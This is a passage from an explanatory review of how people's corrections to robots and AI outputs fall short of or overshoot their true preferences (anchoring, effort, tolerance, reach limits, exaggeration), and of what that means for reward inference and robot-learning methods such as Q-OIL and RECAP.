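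The person who thinks that 0.5 is right is anchored, meaning that the first value they saw, the height the robot chose, has pulled their later judgement towards it. Unlike someone saving effort, who knows that a better result exists but decides it isn't worth the trouble, an anchored person believes the result is right. Both stop while something better remains, which breaks the same premise of the demonstration reading.

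Asking people whether they are satisfied can identify those who stopped correcting to save effort, but not those who anchored on the first attempt. The person with the tired arm can answer that lower would be better. The anchored person will sincerely say yes, even though the height is wrong. To detect anchoring, a researcher has to change or remove the first attempt and see whether similar people settle on a different height.

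### Why estimates stay near the starting point

In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) asked people to estimate quantities such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. They first spun a wheel of fortune to get a number between 0 and 100. People said whether the true value was higher or lower, then moved up or down from the number to their own estimate. The median estimate was 25 in a group whose wheel gave 10, and 45 in a group whose wheel gave 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

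Starting numbers 55 apart thus led to estimates 20 apart. In terms of the mug example, we would expect this result if both groups were moving toward about 34 and stopped after 64 per cent of the distance. Saving physical effort can't explain why they stopped short, since 34 is no harder to write down than 25.

One explanation is that people adjust only until they are just inside the range of values they find plausible, an idea that Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996) credit to Quattrone and co-workers. Epley and Gilovich (2006), in *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, found support for it with anchors that people supply themselves. For instance, Americans estimating the boiling point of water on Mount Everest often recall 212°F and work downwards. If they stop at the first temperature that seems plausible, their estimate will be too high.

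Suppose that the person with the mug has a best height h* and that any height within a distance w of it looks right to them. If they stop at the near edge of this range, the corrected height is

$$h_C = \begin{cases} h^* + w & \text{if } h_R > h^* + w \\ h_R & \text{if } |h_R - h^*| \le w \\ h^* - w & \text{if } h_R < h^* - w \end{cases}$$

With h* = 0.2 and w = 0.15, a mug that starts at 0.8 ends at 0.35, and a mug that starts at 0 ends at 0.05. The demonstration reading gives weights of 0.65 and 0.95. The error is 0.15 both times, even though the robot's original mistake was three times as large in the first case. If the person instead corrected a constant fraction of the mistake, the error would be proportional to the mistake. The formula also implies that the person won't correct a mug that starts between 0.05 and 0.35.

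A machine's first attempt is an anchor that comes from outside, and people may not adjust from it as they do from anchors they generate themselves. In *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic*, Epley and Gilovich (2001) found that people describing their thinking mentioned adjusting only from anchors of their own. Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010), in *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment*, argue that the difference is not fundamental. They found that motivation to be accurate increases adjustment from both kinds of anchor, provided that people know which way to adjust. They attribute the usual insufficient adjustment partly to weak motivation and partly to the wide range of values that most people find plausible. Encouraging more care might therefore help someone lowering a mug, who knows the direction, but it may help less when someone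 is editing a paragraph and can't tell whether it is too forceful or too mild.

Stopping early can also be a sensible use of time. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017), in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, suppose that a person considers one small change to their estimate after another, and tends to accept changes that make it more plausible. After enough changes, the estimate is correct on average and no longer depends on the starting point. But each change takes time, so the model sets the number of changes t to minimize

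$$\mathbb{E}\,|\hat{x}_t - x| + c\,t$$

where x is the true value, x̂_t is the estimate after t changes, and c is the cost of one change. The best t turns out to be very small, which leaves the estimate closer to the anchor than it should be. As a rough illustration, suppose that each change halves the error in the mug's height, which starts at 0.6. The first change saves 0.3 and the second saves 0.15. If a change costs 0.2, it is best to make one and stop at 0.5.

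On this account, anchoring saves mental effort. It still differs from the case of the tired arm, since a person who stops thinking at 0.5 has not worked out that 0.2 would be better and so has nothing better to report. Lieder and colleagues add that a value someone else mentions is often a reasonable clue. A person who knows little about carrying mugs might assume that the robot's designers had a reason for choosing 0.8.

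They also review earlier experiments in which the pull grows with the distance between the anchor and the truth, but levels off once the anchor is unrealistic. The resulting error is somewhere between a constant fraction of that distance and a fixed shortfall. Expertise seems to reduce the pull, though it doesn't always remove it. Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, in *Anchoring effect*, describe judges who considered a prosecutor's demand before passing sentence. A demand of 34 months led to sentences almost 8 months longer than a demand of 12 months did, although the "prosecutor" was a computer science student. This example is closer to corrections than the wheel of fortune is, since a judge's sentence, like a correction, expresses a view of what should happen.

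Psychologists disagree more about what causes anchoring than about whether it occurs. According to the rival theory of selective accessibility, an anchor brings to mind facts that fit it, so people judge from a biased sample of what they know. *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring* argues that both mechanisms play a role. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) attributes some of the effect to reluctance to make adjustments that feel too large.

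Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) consider selective accessibility already refuted, and present evidence against the adjustment theory too in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*. The adjustment theory holds that people move away from an anchor step by step and stop too soon, so giving them less time should leave them closer to it. Four preregistered studies with 898 participants did not find this effect. One study used classic questions, such as the top speed of a house cat, and a time limit that cut the average response from 9.9 to 4.2 seconds. Anchoring was strong, but no stronger under the time limit. Röseler and colleagues would discard the current version of the theory, though they think a version in which people adjust back and forth might work.

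The evidence on what strengthens or weakens anchoring is also shaky. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists two attempts to replicate parts of Epley and Gilovich's 2006 work. One found no evidence that warning people in advance changes how far they adjust. The other found robust anchoring, but its report advised caution about the factors thought to influence it.

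Röseler and colleagues also report a result that matters more for robots, which is that anchoring largely disappeared in the two studies that departed from the usual format. In one, people answered on a visual scale, and in the other, they chose between two options. The two-option study had only 60 participants, so it could have missed a modest effect. Still, guiding a robot's arm is more like moving a marker along a scale than typing a number, so the classic experiments may overstate how strongly a robot's path anchors the person who corrects it.

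### Annotators who edited a parser's output

The evidence is more direct for people who correct written machine output. In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) studied how researchers produce gold standards, the trusted answers used to train and score language software. Annotators often make a gold standard for grammar by correcting the output of a parser, a program that analyses sentences, instead of annotating from scratch.

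The annotators in this experiment marked each word's part of speech, its head (the word it depends on) and the relation between the two, such as subject or object. They were five MIT students majoring or minoring in linguistics. They had trained for two months and then annotated about 800 sentences each over another five months.

The experiment used 360 sentences (6,979 words) from essays by learners of English. For each sentence, Berzak and colleagues randomly assigned the five students different jobs. One annotated the sentence from scratch, a second reviewed that annotation, a third reviewed the output of the Turbo parser, and a fourth reviewed the output of the RBG parser. The fifth later judged the quality of the results. This gave three gold standards for the same sentences, one based on a human annotation and one on each parser's output.

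Two details of the design help isolate the effect of the starting point. Human reviewers checked every standard without knowing whether they were looking at a person's work or a program's. They also had to mark each word as approved, so they could not approve a word by overlooking it.

Berzak and colleagues then scored both parsers against all three standards. Each score below is the percentage of words that the parser gave both the right head and the right label.

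| Gold standard | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Human-based | 82.29 | 82.05 |
| Turbo-based | 89.16 | 84.86 |
| RBG-based | 84.42 | 87.87 |

Turbo and RBG score about equally well on the human-based standard, but each parser outscores the other on the standard that started from its own output. Someone who used the Turbo-based standard to choose a parser would wrongly conclude that Turbo was clearly better. Turbo's measured error rate is 39 per cent lower on the Turbo-based standard than on the human-based one, and RBG's is 32 per cent lower on the RBG-based standard. For parts of speech, the average reduction is 49 per cent. Each parser also scores higher on the standard based on the other parser's output than on the human-based one, which suggests that the two parsers make some of the same choices that annotators would not have made on their own.

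Turbo differs from the human-based standard on 17.7 per cent of words, but reviewers of its output changed only 10.8 per cent. They therefore made about 61 per cent as many changes as we would expect from people the parser had not influenced. For RBG, the figure is 68 per cent. These are rough estimates of the fraction corrected because they compare only the number of changes, and the reviewers may not have changed the words on which the parser and the standard differ.

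The lighter editing also lowered quality. The judges compared the standards wherever they differed, without knowing which was which. They preferred the human-based answer to the Turbo-based one 62 to 64 per cent of the time, depending on the type of annotation, and to the RBG-based one 57 to 61 per cent of the time. This preference was strongest, at 74 to 85 per cent, where a reviewer had approved an answer that only one parser gave. Where both parsers agreed on an answer that differed from the human-based one, the judges were split almost evenly on parts of speech and labels, and leaned towards the human-based answer on heads. Berzak and colleagues suggest, as a compromise, that annotators review only the words on which several parsers agree and annotate the rest from scratch.

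The reviewers may partly have been saving effort, because approving an answer takes less typing than replacing it, and nobody asked them how sure they were. But they were trained annotators with months of practice who had to respond to every word, so carelessness is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The results conflict with an influential earlier experiment by Marcus and co-workers, who developed the Penn Treebank, a large collection of annotated English. They found that correcting a program's part-of-speech tags was faster than starting from scratch and gave better, more consistent results. Berzak and colleagues added a review of the annotations made from scratch and had judges rank the competing answers. They also question whether consistency is a good sign. Annotators in the earlier experiment agreed on 96.5 per cent of words when they corrected the same output, compared with 92.8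 per cent when they worked from scratch. Anchoring would raise agreement even if it made the answers worse, because it would pull all the annotators towards the same output.

A learner that treated the Turbo-based standard as optimal would mistake some of Turbo's habits for the annotators' preferences, though nobody inferred a reward in this experiment.

### Labels, translations and opinions

Crowdworkers respond similarly to a language model's suggestions. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 410 people labelled quotes from community conversations in New York and Boston with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. Control groups worked without help, while other groups saw a language model's suggested labels, either as a line of text below the quote or as highlighted options. The suggestions significantly changed which labels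 people chose. When Schroeder and colleagues used the assisted labels as the correct answers, the language models' measured performance rose, as the parsers' had.

Saved effort is a poor explanation for the shift towards the model's labels. In the main New York experiment, people took an average of 54 seconds per quote without suggestions and 66 to 91 seconds with them, though an extra question about the suggestions accounts for some of the difference. Those who saw the suggestions as text still had to enter every label themselves. They also felt more confident in their answers than the control group, so asking about satisfaction would have made the assisted labels look better. But the workers may have been using the suggestions as a reasonable clue to an unfamiliar set of themes. These quotes often have several plausible labels, so moving towards the model's choice is not necessarily a mistake.

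Translators who correct machine translations also stay close to the draft, but possibly for a different reason. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda et al., 2026) uses translators' corrections to the output of older systems, and observes that these corrections keep much of the older systems' wording and sentence structure because the translators were editing rather than translating afresh. No group translated from scratch, so the draft's influence is hard to measure. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) compares translators with experts in language technology and finds that the translators changed less, by more than 10 points on a standard measure of editing. It suggests that they were following professional guidelines for post-editing. A translator following them may know that they would have written the sentence differently, in which case they are not anchored.

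A large study of opinion writing is harder to classify. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs about political proposals. An AI model then produced another paragraph from a writer's numerical rating of the proposal, their bullet points or their own full paragraph. The writers had to edit the AI paragraph until it reflected their opinion. They changed it only 23 per cent of the time, and their edits were usually very small. Röttger and colleagues had planned to analyse the size of the edits, but because edits were much rarer and smaller than expected, they instead analysed whether people made any.

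The final paragraphs still differed from the writers' own. Readers who did not know AI was involved rated them 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on 100-point scales. Most writers said they would not want AI to make them seem more extreme. Yet they preferred the AI paragraph to their own in 63 per cent of cases, and in about half of those they said it reflected their opinion better.

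This shows that writers edited lightly, but not that they were anchored. They might have left the draft's tone alone because it had come to seem right, which would be anchoring, because changing it was too much trouble, or because they noticed it but accepted it in exchange for clearer prose. In a follow-up with 669 writers, warnings that AI makes opinions seem more extreme did not change how often people edited. This makes it less likely that writers were simply unaware of the problem, but it is compatible with all three explanations.

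Another follow-up came closer to testing anchoring by varying the draft. For some paragraphs, Röttger and colleagues generated several drafts and picked the one they predicted would best match how extreme the writer's own text seemed. This cut the exaggeration in the AI-assisted paragraphs from 7.4 points to 3.4, so what people would endorse depended on which draft they received. But the chosen drafts seemed less clear and less confident, and fewer writers preferred them to their own text. A cleaner test would give people with the same opinions drafts that differed only in how extreme they were.

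People sometimes edit heavily. For *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) paid 18 writers with formal training to improve 1,057 AI-written paragraphs of fiction and creative non-fiction. The writers made 8,035 edits, or about 7.6 per paragraph. Their task was to improve the writing, whereas Röttger and colleagues' writers only had to make the text reflect their opinion. Heavy editors can still be anchored, since a writer can change many phrases and keep a structure they would not have chosen themselves.

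### When people with the same tastes endorse different results

Suppose two people have the same tastes and would both carry the mug at 0.2. One robot starts at 0.8 and the other at 0. Each person corrects half the distance to 0.2, so the mugs end up at 0.5 and 0.1, and each person sincerely says this is the height they want. The demonstration reading gives weights of 0.5 and 0.9. Whether these weights are biased depends on whether the robots' starting heights changed the two people's preferences.

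On one view, both people wanted 0.2 all along and the robot's first attempt led them to misreport it. Both inferred rewards are then wrong, one by 0.3 and the other by 0.1. The two people may have been sincere, but people can be mistaken about what they would like best. This view fits the wheel of fortune experiment, where the true share of African countries in the United Nations was the same whatever number came up. If it is right, the two people should change their minds and move towards each other when they see both heights side by side or learn how much the starting point influenced them.

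On the other view, neither person had an exact height in mind until they started correcting. They may have had only a general wish to keep the mug low, which the robot's attempt helped turn into a definite preference. In that case, the weights of 0.5 and 0.9 correctly describe two people who now want different things. Work on gambles gives this view some support. Chapman and Johnson (2002) describe how people pricing a gamble start from the amount of money at stake and adjust from there. Unlike a fact about the United Nations, the price of a gamble has no correct value independent of the person pricing it.

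The choice between these views can change whether a robot's next action counts as a mistake. In the earlier shelf example, the robot picks the gap at 0.7 over the one at 0.1. This is a mistake if the person really wants 0.2, but it is the right choice if correcting the robot gave them a lasting preference for 0.5.

It therefore matters whether the preference lasts. If next week the same person corrects a robot that starts at 0 and stops correcting it at 0.1, then the earlier weight of 0.5 described, at most, what they wanted on one occasion. Even if it was accurate then, it would poorly predict their choices in new situations.

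If people misreport their preferences after seeing a draft, we need another way to find out what they really want, and the usual choice is to look at what they do without a draft. But people who start from scratch have anchors too, such as the recalled boiling point in the Everest example. Someone who carries the mug themselves might be influenced by the height of the cabinet it came from. If drafts instead form people's preferences, this problem doesn't arise, but it becomes hard to criticize a system for steering people, because whatever a person sincerely accepted would count as what they wanted, even if the draft was designed to steer them.

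The answer may also differ between features of the same text. The writers in Röttger and colleagues' study rated their agreement with each proposal before they saw the AI paragraph. Readers judged the writers' attitudes less accurately from the AI-assisted text than from the writers' own, which suggests that the AI-assisted text misrepresented views the writers already held. But the writers may have had no prior preference about sentence length or word choice, so the draft could have formed one. Similarly, Berzak and colleagues' judges usually rejected answers that only one parser gave but were often split when both parsers agreed. Some of the reviewers' choices were probably mistakes, and others may have been acceptable alternatives.

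An experimenter can measure the influence of the first attempt without settling the question. If two groups have the same tastes, start from different weights θ_A and θ_B, and correct the same fraction, the earlier formula for the inferred weight gives

$$\hat\theta_A - \hat\theta_B = (1-\eta)(\theta_A - \theta_B)$$

The true weight cancels out. In the example, starting weights of 0.2 and 1 lead to inferred weights of 0.5 and 0.9, so η is 0.5. If people misreport their preferences, 1 − η is the share of the robot's original error that survives the correction, but if drafts form preferences, it is how much the robot shaped what people want.

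## Corrections that stop before the best behaviour

A person can let go of the mug at 0.5 without being anchored there. They may know that 0.2 would be better but stop because more pushing isn't worth the effort, the mug is close enough that they no longer care, or they can't move the arm any lower. A robot that treats the result as optimal gets the reward wrong in all three cases, but the size of its error depends on its starting height in a different way in each.

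### Stopping to save effort

In the height example, the person's reward is −(h − h*)² plus a constant. Suppose that moving the mug away from the robot's height h_R also costs effort, and that the cost grows with the square of the distance. The person then chooses the height that maximizes

$$-(h-h^*)^2 - \lambda\,(h-h_R)^2$$

where λ says how much they mind the effort compared with an error in height. Setting the slope to zero gives

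$$h_C = \frac{h^* + \lambda h_R}{1+\lambda}$$

The corrected height is a weighted average of the height the person wants and the height the robot chose. Subtracting h_R from both sides shows that the fraction corrected is

$$\eta = \frac{1}{1+\lambda}$$

With λ = 1, the person corrects half the distance and stops at 0.5. With λ = 0.25, they correct 80 per cent of it and stop at 0.32.

This person is fully rational. Pushing the mug from 0.5 down to 0.4 would gain 0.05 units of reward from the better height but lose 0.07 to the extra effort. The error comes from the robot's model, which leaves out effort and therefore treats 0.5 as the best height. A robot that knew λ could solve the formula for h* and recover 0.2. It usually doesn't know λ, but it can infer it from corrections that start at several different heights.

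Bajcsy and colleagues do include a penalty of this form in their model of the person pushing the robot's arm, but it has no effect on what their robot learns. The exact likelihood contains a sum over all possible trajectories, and the penalty matters because it appears in that sum. To make learning fast enough to happen during the task, they approximate the sum by expanding around the robot's own trajectory. The penalty is then the same for all weights and drops out, which leaves the rule

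$$\hat\theta_{\text{new}} = \hat\theta_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,\big(\Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R)\big)$$

where α is a step size that the designer chooses. In the height example, one application of this rule after a push from 0.8 to 0.5 raises the weight by 0.6α. A step size of 0.5 gives a weight of 0.5, the same as the demonstration reading, and a step size of 1 gives the true weight of 0.8. In general the right step size is (1 + λ)/2, so a designer who picks α is in effect guessing how much people mind the effort.

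Much of the work on physical corrections assumes that people trade precision against effort. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, found no earlier test of this assumption and ran one. Sixty people each supervised a robot arm through 64 attempts to place coloured shapes in matching holes, and could grab the arm at any time. The researchers measured effort by the torque people applied in their first correction of each attempt, and precision by how close the gripper was to the correct position and rotation when people let go.

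Effort and precision had a weak positive correlation in all six versions of the experiment. This fits the assumption but doesn't establish it, because an unfinished push takes less torque and ends further from the target whatever the person's reason for stopping. People also had a reason to stop early that has little to do with tiredness. Once they let go, the robot planned its own path to the nearest hole, so they only had to bring it close to the right one. Bajcsy and colleagues' experiment can't show whether the assumption holds either, because they told participants to correct the robot with as little physical intervention as possible.

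The squared cost is also only one possibility. If effort costs a fixed amount c per unit of distance, the person stops at h* + c/2 when the robot starts too high, however far away it starts. With c = 0.2, they leave the mug at 0.3, and they don't touch a mug that starts within 0.1 of the height they want. To an observer, this looks the same as not caring about small differences.

### Stopping within a tolerance

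Suppose a person wants the mug at about 0.2 and is equally happy with any height within 0.1 of that. They stop correcting as soon as the mug is within this range. The anchored person also stops at the first height that looks right, but this person has no mistaken belief about which height is best. They leave the mug at 0.3 if the robot starts too high, and at 0.1 if another robot starts at 0. Treating these corrections as demonstrations gives a weight of 0.7 in the first case and 0.9 in the second, even though the person is the same.

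Neither robot does any harm in the original task, since 0.3 and 0.1 both suit the person. The harm appears when the robots have to choose between shelf gaps at heights 0.1 and 0.45. The robot with a weight of 0.7 treats 0.3 as the ideal height, so it picks the nearer gap, at 0.45, which the person objects to. The robot with a weight of 0.9 picks the gap at 0.1, which the person is content with.

Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, similarly distinguish acceptable from desired behaviour. A correction may show an acceptable recovery, which the person prefers to the robot's behaviour but would not have chosen from the start. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of an operator who takes over from a robot washing a cup. The operator may stop the cup from falling, put it back in position or finish washing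 it, and a robot should learn something different from each. Stopping the fall, for example, doesn't show how the operator would like the cup washed.

Tolerance also varies with the robot's success rate. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, half the participants supervised a robot that would have succeeded in 75 per cent of its attempts without help, and the other half supervised one that would have succeeded in 25 per cent. People gave the better robot less leeway, although the researchers had expected them to trust it and give it more. When the robot's motion didn't disguise where it was heading, people interrupted the better robot with about 15 per cent of its path left and the worse one with about 4 per cent left.

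People also failed to correct 11 per cent of the worse robot's mistakes, compared with 3 per cent of the better robot's. They interrupted 10 per cent of the better robot's attempts that would have succeeded, compared with 2 per cent of the worse robot's. Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a capable robot to a higher standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt. Their timing analysis treats all corrections as independent, although each person made many, so it may overstate how certain the result is. The rates of missed and unnecessary corrections avoid this problem because they use one figure per participant.

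These results concern when people start correcting a robot. The experiment did not test whether the same tolerance also determines when they stop. If it does, the robots with the most to learn get the least precise corrections.

### Limits on what people can produce

A person may be unable to move the arm as far as they want. Suppose they can move it by at most 0.3. They can then bring a mug from 0.8 only to 0.5, but can bring one from 0.5 all the way to 0.2. The table compares this person with the two already described. Each cell gives the height at which the person stops, followed by the weight inferred under the demonstration reading. The true weight is 0.8.

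| Robot's starting height | Saves effort (λ = 1) | Tolerance of 0.1 | Can move the arm 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 → 0.5 | 0.3 → 0.7 | 0.5 → 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 → 0.65 | 0.3 → 0.7 | 0.2 → 0.8 |
| 0 | 0.1 → 0.9 | 0.1 → 0.9 | 0.2 → 0.8 |

A single correction is not enough to tell why the person stopped. Starting from 0.8, someone saving effort and someone at the limit of their reach both stop at 0.5, and starting from 0, someone saving effort and someone who tolerates some error both stop at 0.1.

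Some limits are mental. People who steer a robot remotely have to work out how their movements translate into the robot's, and quickly, because they usually take over when something is going wrong.

*ROVE* (2026), from XPENG Robotics, describes how hard this is with a humanoid robot. The operator wears motion-capture equipment, sees through a headset and has to match the robot's posture before taking control. They can't feel what the robot's hands are touching, and the robot's joints don't move quite as theirs do. Even skilled operators hesitate, pull the hands back or spend a while adapting to the robot's position before they make any progress. The resulting trajectory therefore begins with movements nobody wanted, and treating it as optimal means treating those movements as optimal too.

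### Measuring the quality of takeovers

Measuring how far a correction falls short requires knowing what the best behaviour would have been. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) trained a separate reference policy for this purpose. Eight people with experience of operating robots remotely supervised a simulated arm while it learned three pick-and-place and assembly tasks. They watched two camera views and could take over with a 3D mouse. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 time steps, roughly 40,000 of them under human control.

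For each task, reinforcement learning produced the reference policy and a function Q*(s, a), which estimates the value of taking action a in situation s and acting well from then on. The only reward is for completing the task, and every step of delay multiplies it by a discount factor γ slightly below 1. An action that leaves the goal n steps away therefore has a value of about γⁿ, and taking logarithms turns values back into numbers of steps. The suboptimality of an action is

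$$\text{Subopt}(s,a) = \frac{n(s,a)}{n(s,a^*)}$$

where a* is the best action in that situation. A score of 1 is optimal. A score of 2 means that the remaining task will take twice as long as it would have after the best action.

The participants' takeover actions had an average score of 3.16, compared with 1.91 for human demonstrations, where lower is better. Takeovers scored worse than demonstrations for every participant, which suggests that correcting a robot adds errors beyond those people make when they do the whole task. Teegavarapu and colleagues also scored each stretch of human control by how quickly it brought the robot closer to the goal. In 83 per cent of the stretches, the robot progressed more slowly than it would have under an expert. This includes 30 per cent in which the robot ended up further from the goal than when the person took over.

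The takeovers were still useful on the whole. Depending on the participant, the person's action had a higher value than the robot's in 52 to 70 per cent of corrections. But even a robot that assumed only that each of the person's actions was better than its own would be wrong in the other 30 to 48 per cent.

The scores measure speed, which may not be all that the participants cared about. Someone who moves slowly to avoid knocking things over gets a poor score even if they do exactly what they want. The average is also sensitive to small delays near the end of a task. For example, wasting four steps when the goal is two steps away gives a score of 3. The values are also estimates from reinforcement learning, so some of the apparent suboptimality may be estimation error. The results show that takeovers are poor demonstrations of how to finish quickly, but not that they misrepresent the person's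 own reward.

### Taking over when progress stalls

Many models of intervention assume that people react to a bad action. In Teegavarapu and colleagues' data, the robot's actions were about as good just before takeovers as at other times. What differed was the robot's recent progress. They therefore modelled the probability of a takeover as depending on how much the value of the robot's situation, V*, had changed over the last k steps:

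$$P(\text{takeover}) = \begin{cases} p_1 & \text{if } V^*(s_t) - V^*(s_{t-k}) < \delta \\ p_2 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The best fit used a nine-step lookback and a threshold of −0.158, so it predicts takeovers after a definite decline rather than just a pause. On held-out data, it identified 61 per cent of the moments when humans intervened, compared with 45 per cent for a rule based on single bad actions and 8 per cent for random guessing at the right overall rate. However, only 17.5 per cent of its positive predictions were correct. The participants were also supposed to step in when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If they were instructed to do so, the result partly reflects that instruction.

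Wang and Fitzgerald found a similar pattern with a physical robot, using 876 corrections from 120 people. They trained one value function on the assumption that value falls from each moment to the next before a correction, and others on the assumption that the corrected path is better than the planned one. They used each function's recent values to predict how soon the person would step in. Predictions from the first function were off by about 0.9 seconds on average, compared with 1.1 to 1.2 seconds for the others. Shuffling the order of the first function's values made its predictions worse, so they depended on how the values changed over time.

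People who wait for progress to stall before intervening often take over from a bad position. The corrected trajectory then shows how they recover, which may differ from how they would have done the task themselves. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that, in the situations where people had intervened, the robot's final policy favoured actions with higher estimated values than the human ones, although both succeeded about 70 to 80 per cent of the time. They suggest that the tasks had several good solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or the right, and that people and robots settled on different ones. But the final policy and the reference values both came from reinforcement learning with the same reward, so the values may be higher for the kinds of solution that reinforcement learning tends to find.

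### Using takeovers to guide exploration

Teegavarapu and colleagues conclude that a robot should use human takeovers as hints about where to explore. Their method, Q-OIL, gives the robot a small bonus for every step under human control. The bonus encourages the robot to try similar actions in similar situations, while the reward for completing the task determines whether it keeps them.

A bonus of this kind could easily backfire. Reinforcement learning passes value backwards from each step to the steps that led to it, so the robot would learn to value the failures that made the person take over. Q-OIL avoids this by training two critics, which are functions that estimate the value of actions. The task critic Q_task learns from the task reward alone. The optimistic critic, which steers the robot's policy, learns to predict

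$$r_{\text{task}} + b\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{human in control}] + \gamma\, Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$$

where s′ and a′ are the next situation and action. Future value comes only from the task critic, so the bonus doesn't spread to the steps before the takeover. When the researchers used a single critic instead, success rates fell as they increased the bonus.

The bonus loses influence as takeovers become a smaller share of the data, so in the long run it should not bias what the robot learns. The method also mildly pushes the robot to imitate the human actions, but the weight on imitation stays fixed, so this argument doesn't rule out bias from that source.

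In tests with four people supervising simulated robots, Q-OIL had higher success rates than all the other methods, including one that imitates takeovers directly. On a physical arm, with one supervisor and three tasks, success was 10 to 50 per cent higher than with the alternatives, and the supervisor intervened almost 30 per cent less. After the researchers used Q-OIL to improve a pretrained two-armed robot, it put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 15 of 30 attempts, while the best alternative never completed the task. These trials were small and all used objects on a table, but Q-OIL did best in each.

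The most informative result about the optimality assumption comes from a simulation in which the researchers varied the quality of the corrections. With a perfect simulated supervisor, most methods did well and imitating the takeovers was competitive. As the supervisor got weaker, the other methods fell further behind Q-OIL. Assuming that corrections are optimal therefore does little harm when they nearly are, but more as they get worse. None of these methods infers the person's reward, so the harm here is that the robot succeeds at its task less often.

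### Robot systems that assume takeovers are good

Several large robot-learning systems of 2025 and 2026 still treat human takeovers as good by assumption, and they too train policies without inferring a reward from the corrections. One prominent example is a vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence, described in *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025). It turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Its training method, RECAP, estimates how much each action in the robot's past attempts improved its chances of finishing the task. RECAP then labels each action as positive or negative, and the robot learns to produce positive ones.

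RECAP skips this evaluation for human corrections and always gives them the positive label. Amin and colleagues found this useful in practice, and call it "reasonable if we assume that human experts always provide good corrective actions". But they also say that experts can't guarantee consistent quality when they interrupt a robot, and that corrections do little to improve subtler qualities such as speed. In the 2026 conference version, they justify the label by analogy with DAgger, a standard imitation method that treats the human's actions as expert. They acknowledge that RECAP could evaluate corrections like any other action, and list the labelling scheme among the choices that worked but may not be the best.

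*Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts RECAP to humanoid robots in shops and keeps RECAP's automatic positive label for corrections, on the grounds that they show the robot how to recover and resume the task. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) says the takeovers that recent self-driving methods collect are high-quality samples, though several of those methods use them only to learn that one course of action is preferable to another.

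Researchers disagree about which systems treat corrections as optimal. *ROVE* includes HIL-SERL, which combines reinforcement learning with human takeovers, among the methods that typically do. Teegavarapu and colleagues, however, regard HIL-SERL as making few assumptions about how people intervene. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), HIL-SERL stores takeovers with both demonstrations and the robot's own experience. The task reward still decides which actions HIL-SERL reinforces, so its assumption is weaker than RECAP's. *UniIntervene++* also describes RLIF, a method that makes no assumption about how good the correction is. RLIF treats the start of a takeover as a penalty for whatever the robot was doing.

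*ROVE* tested the assumption on a humanoid robot that had to wipe marks off a whiteboard and put bread in a toaster. The researchers trained one policy on demonstrations alone and another that also imitated everything operators did during takeovers. The second policy was worse at both tasks and tended to hesitate, as the operators had. The researchers' own method scores the operator's actions with a learned value function and counts the awkward start of each takeover as part of the failure. Over three rounds of training, success rose from 45 to 80 per cent on the whiteboard and from 57 to 87 per cent on the toaster.

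*ROVE* also reports that success on the whiteboard fell from 65 to 50 per cent when the researchers stopped separating out the awkward first part of takeovers, with other settings equal. That is a difference of only three successes in 20 attempts, so the poor result from imitating whole takeovers is stronger evidence that the first part does harm.

RECAP nevertheless works well. It more than doubled how many espressos the robot made per hour and how many items of varied laundry it folded, and one robot made espresso for 13 hours. The robots had ordinary arms with simple grippers, which people can usually steer more smoothly than a humanoid. RECAP also learns from the robot's own attempts and whether they succeeded. In a laundry test, leaving those attempts out made the results worse. A robot that infers its reward only from corrections has nothing to check them against, but one that also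 learns from its own successes and failures can improve on them.

### Corrections that go too far

All the errors so far leave the inferred reward too close to the robot's old one, but people can also overcorrect. *Showing versus doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) compared people doing a task with people deliberately teaching it. In two experiments, the teachers changed their behaviour in ways that a mathematical model of teaching had predicted. A person who pushes a mug down to teach a robot might likewise exaggerate the push to make sure the robot understands.

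Suppose the person believes the robot will keep only three-quarters of any change they make. To end up at 0.2, they push the mug from 0.8 down to 0. The fraction corrected is then 4/3, and the formula for the inferred weight gives 0.2 + (4/3) × 0.6 = 1. A robot that treats the correction as optimal will carry the mug at 0. Like the person saving effort, this person acts sensibly given their beliefs, but here the robot's model leaves out what the person expects the robot to do with the correction.

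Exaggeration can sometimes help. Ho and colleagues found that even standard IRL algorithms learned better from people who were teaching than from people who were just doing the task. Whether exaggeration helps may depend on what the robot has to infer. Pushing the mug down to 0 makes it clearer whether the person dislikes height, but it misleads a robot that has to infer which height the person wants.

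Ho and colleagues studied demonstrations, so their results don't show how often people exaggerate corrections. Losey and colleagues prefer algorithms that account for imperfect teachers over training people to correct robots accurately. Such an algorithm can't assume that people always stop early. If it extrapolates beyond every correction to compensate for people saving effort, its estimate will move even further from the truth when someone has already pushed too far.

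## Errors from what the person left alone or changed by accident

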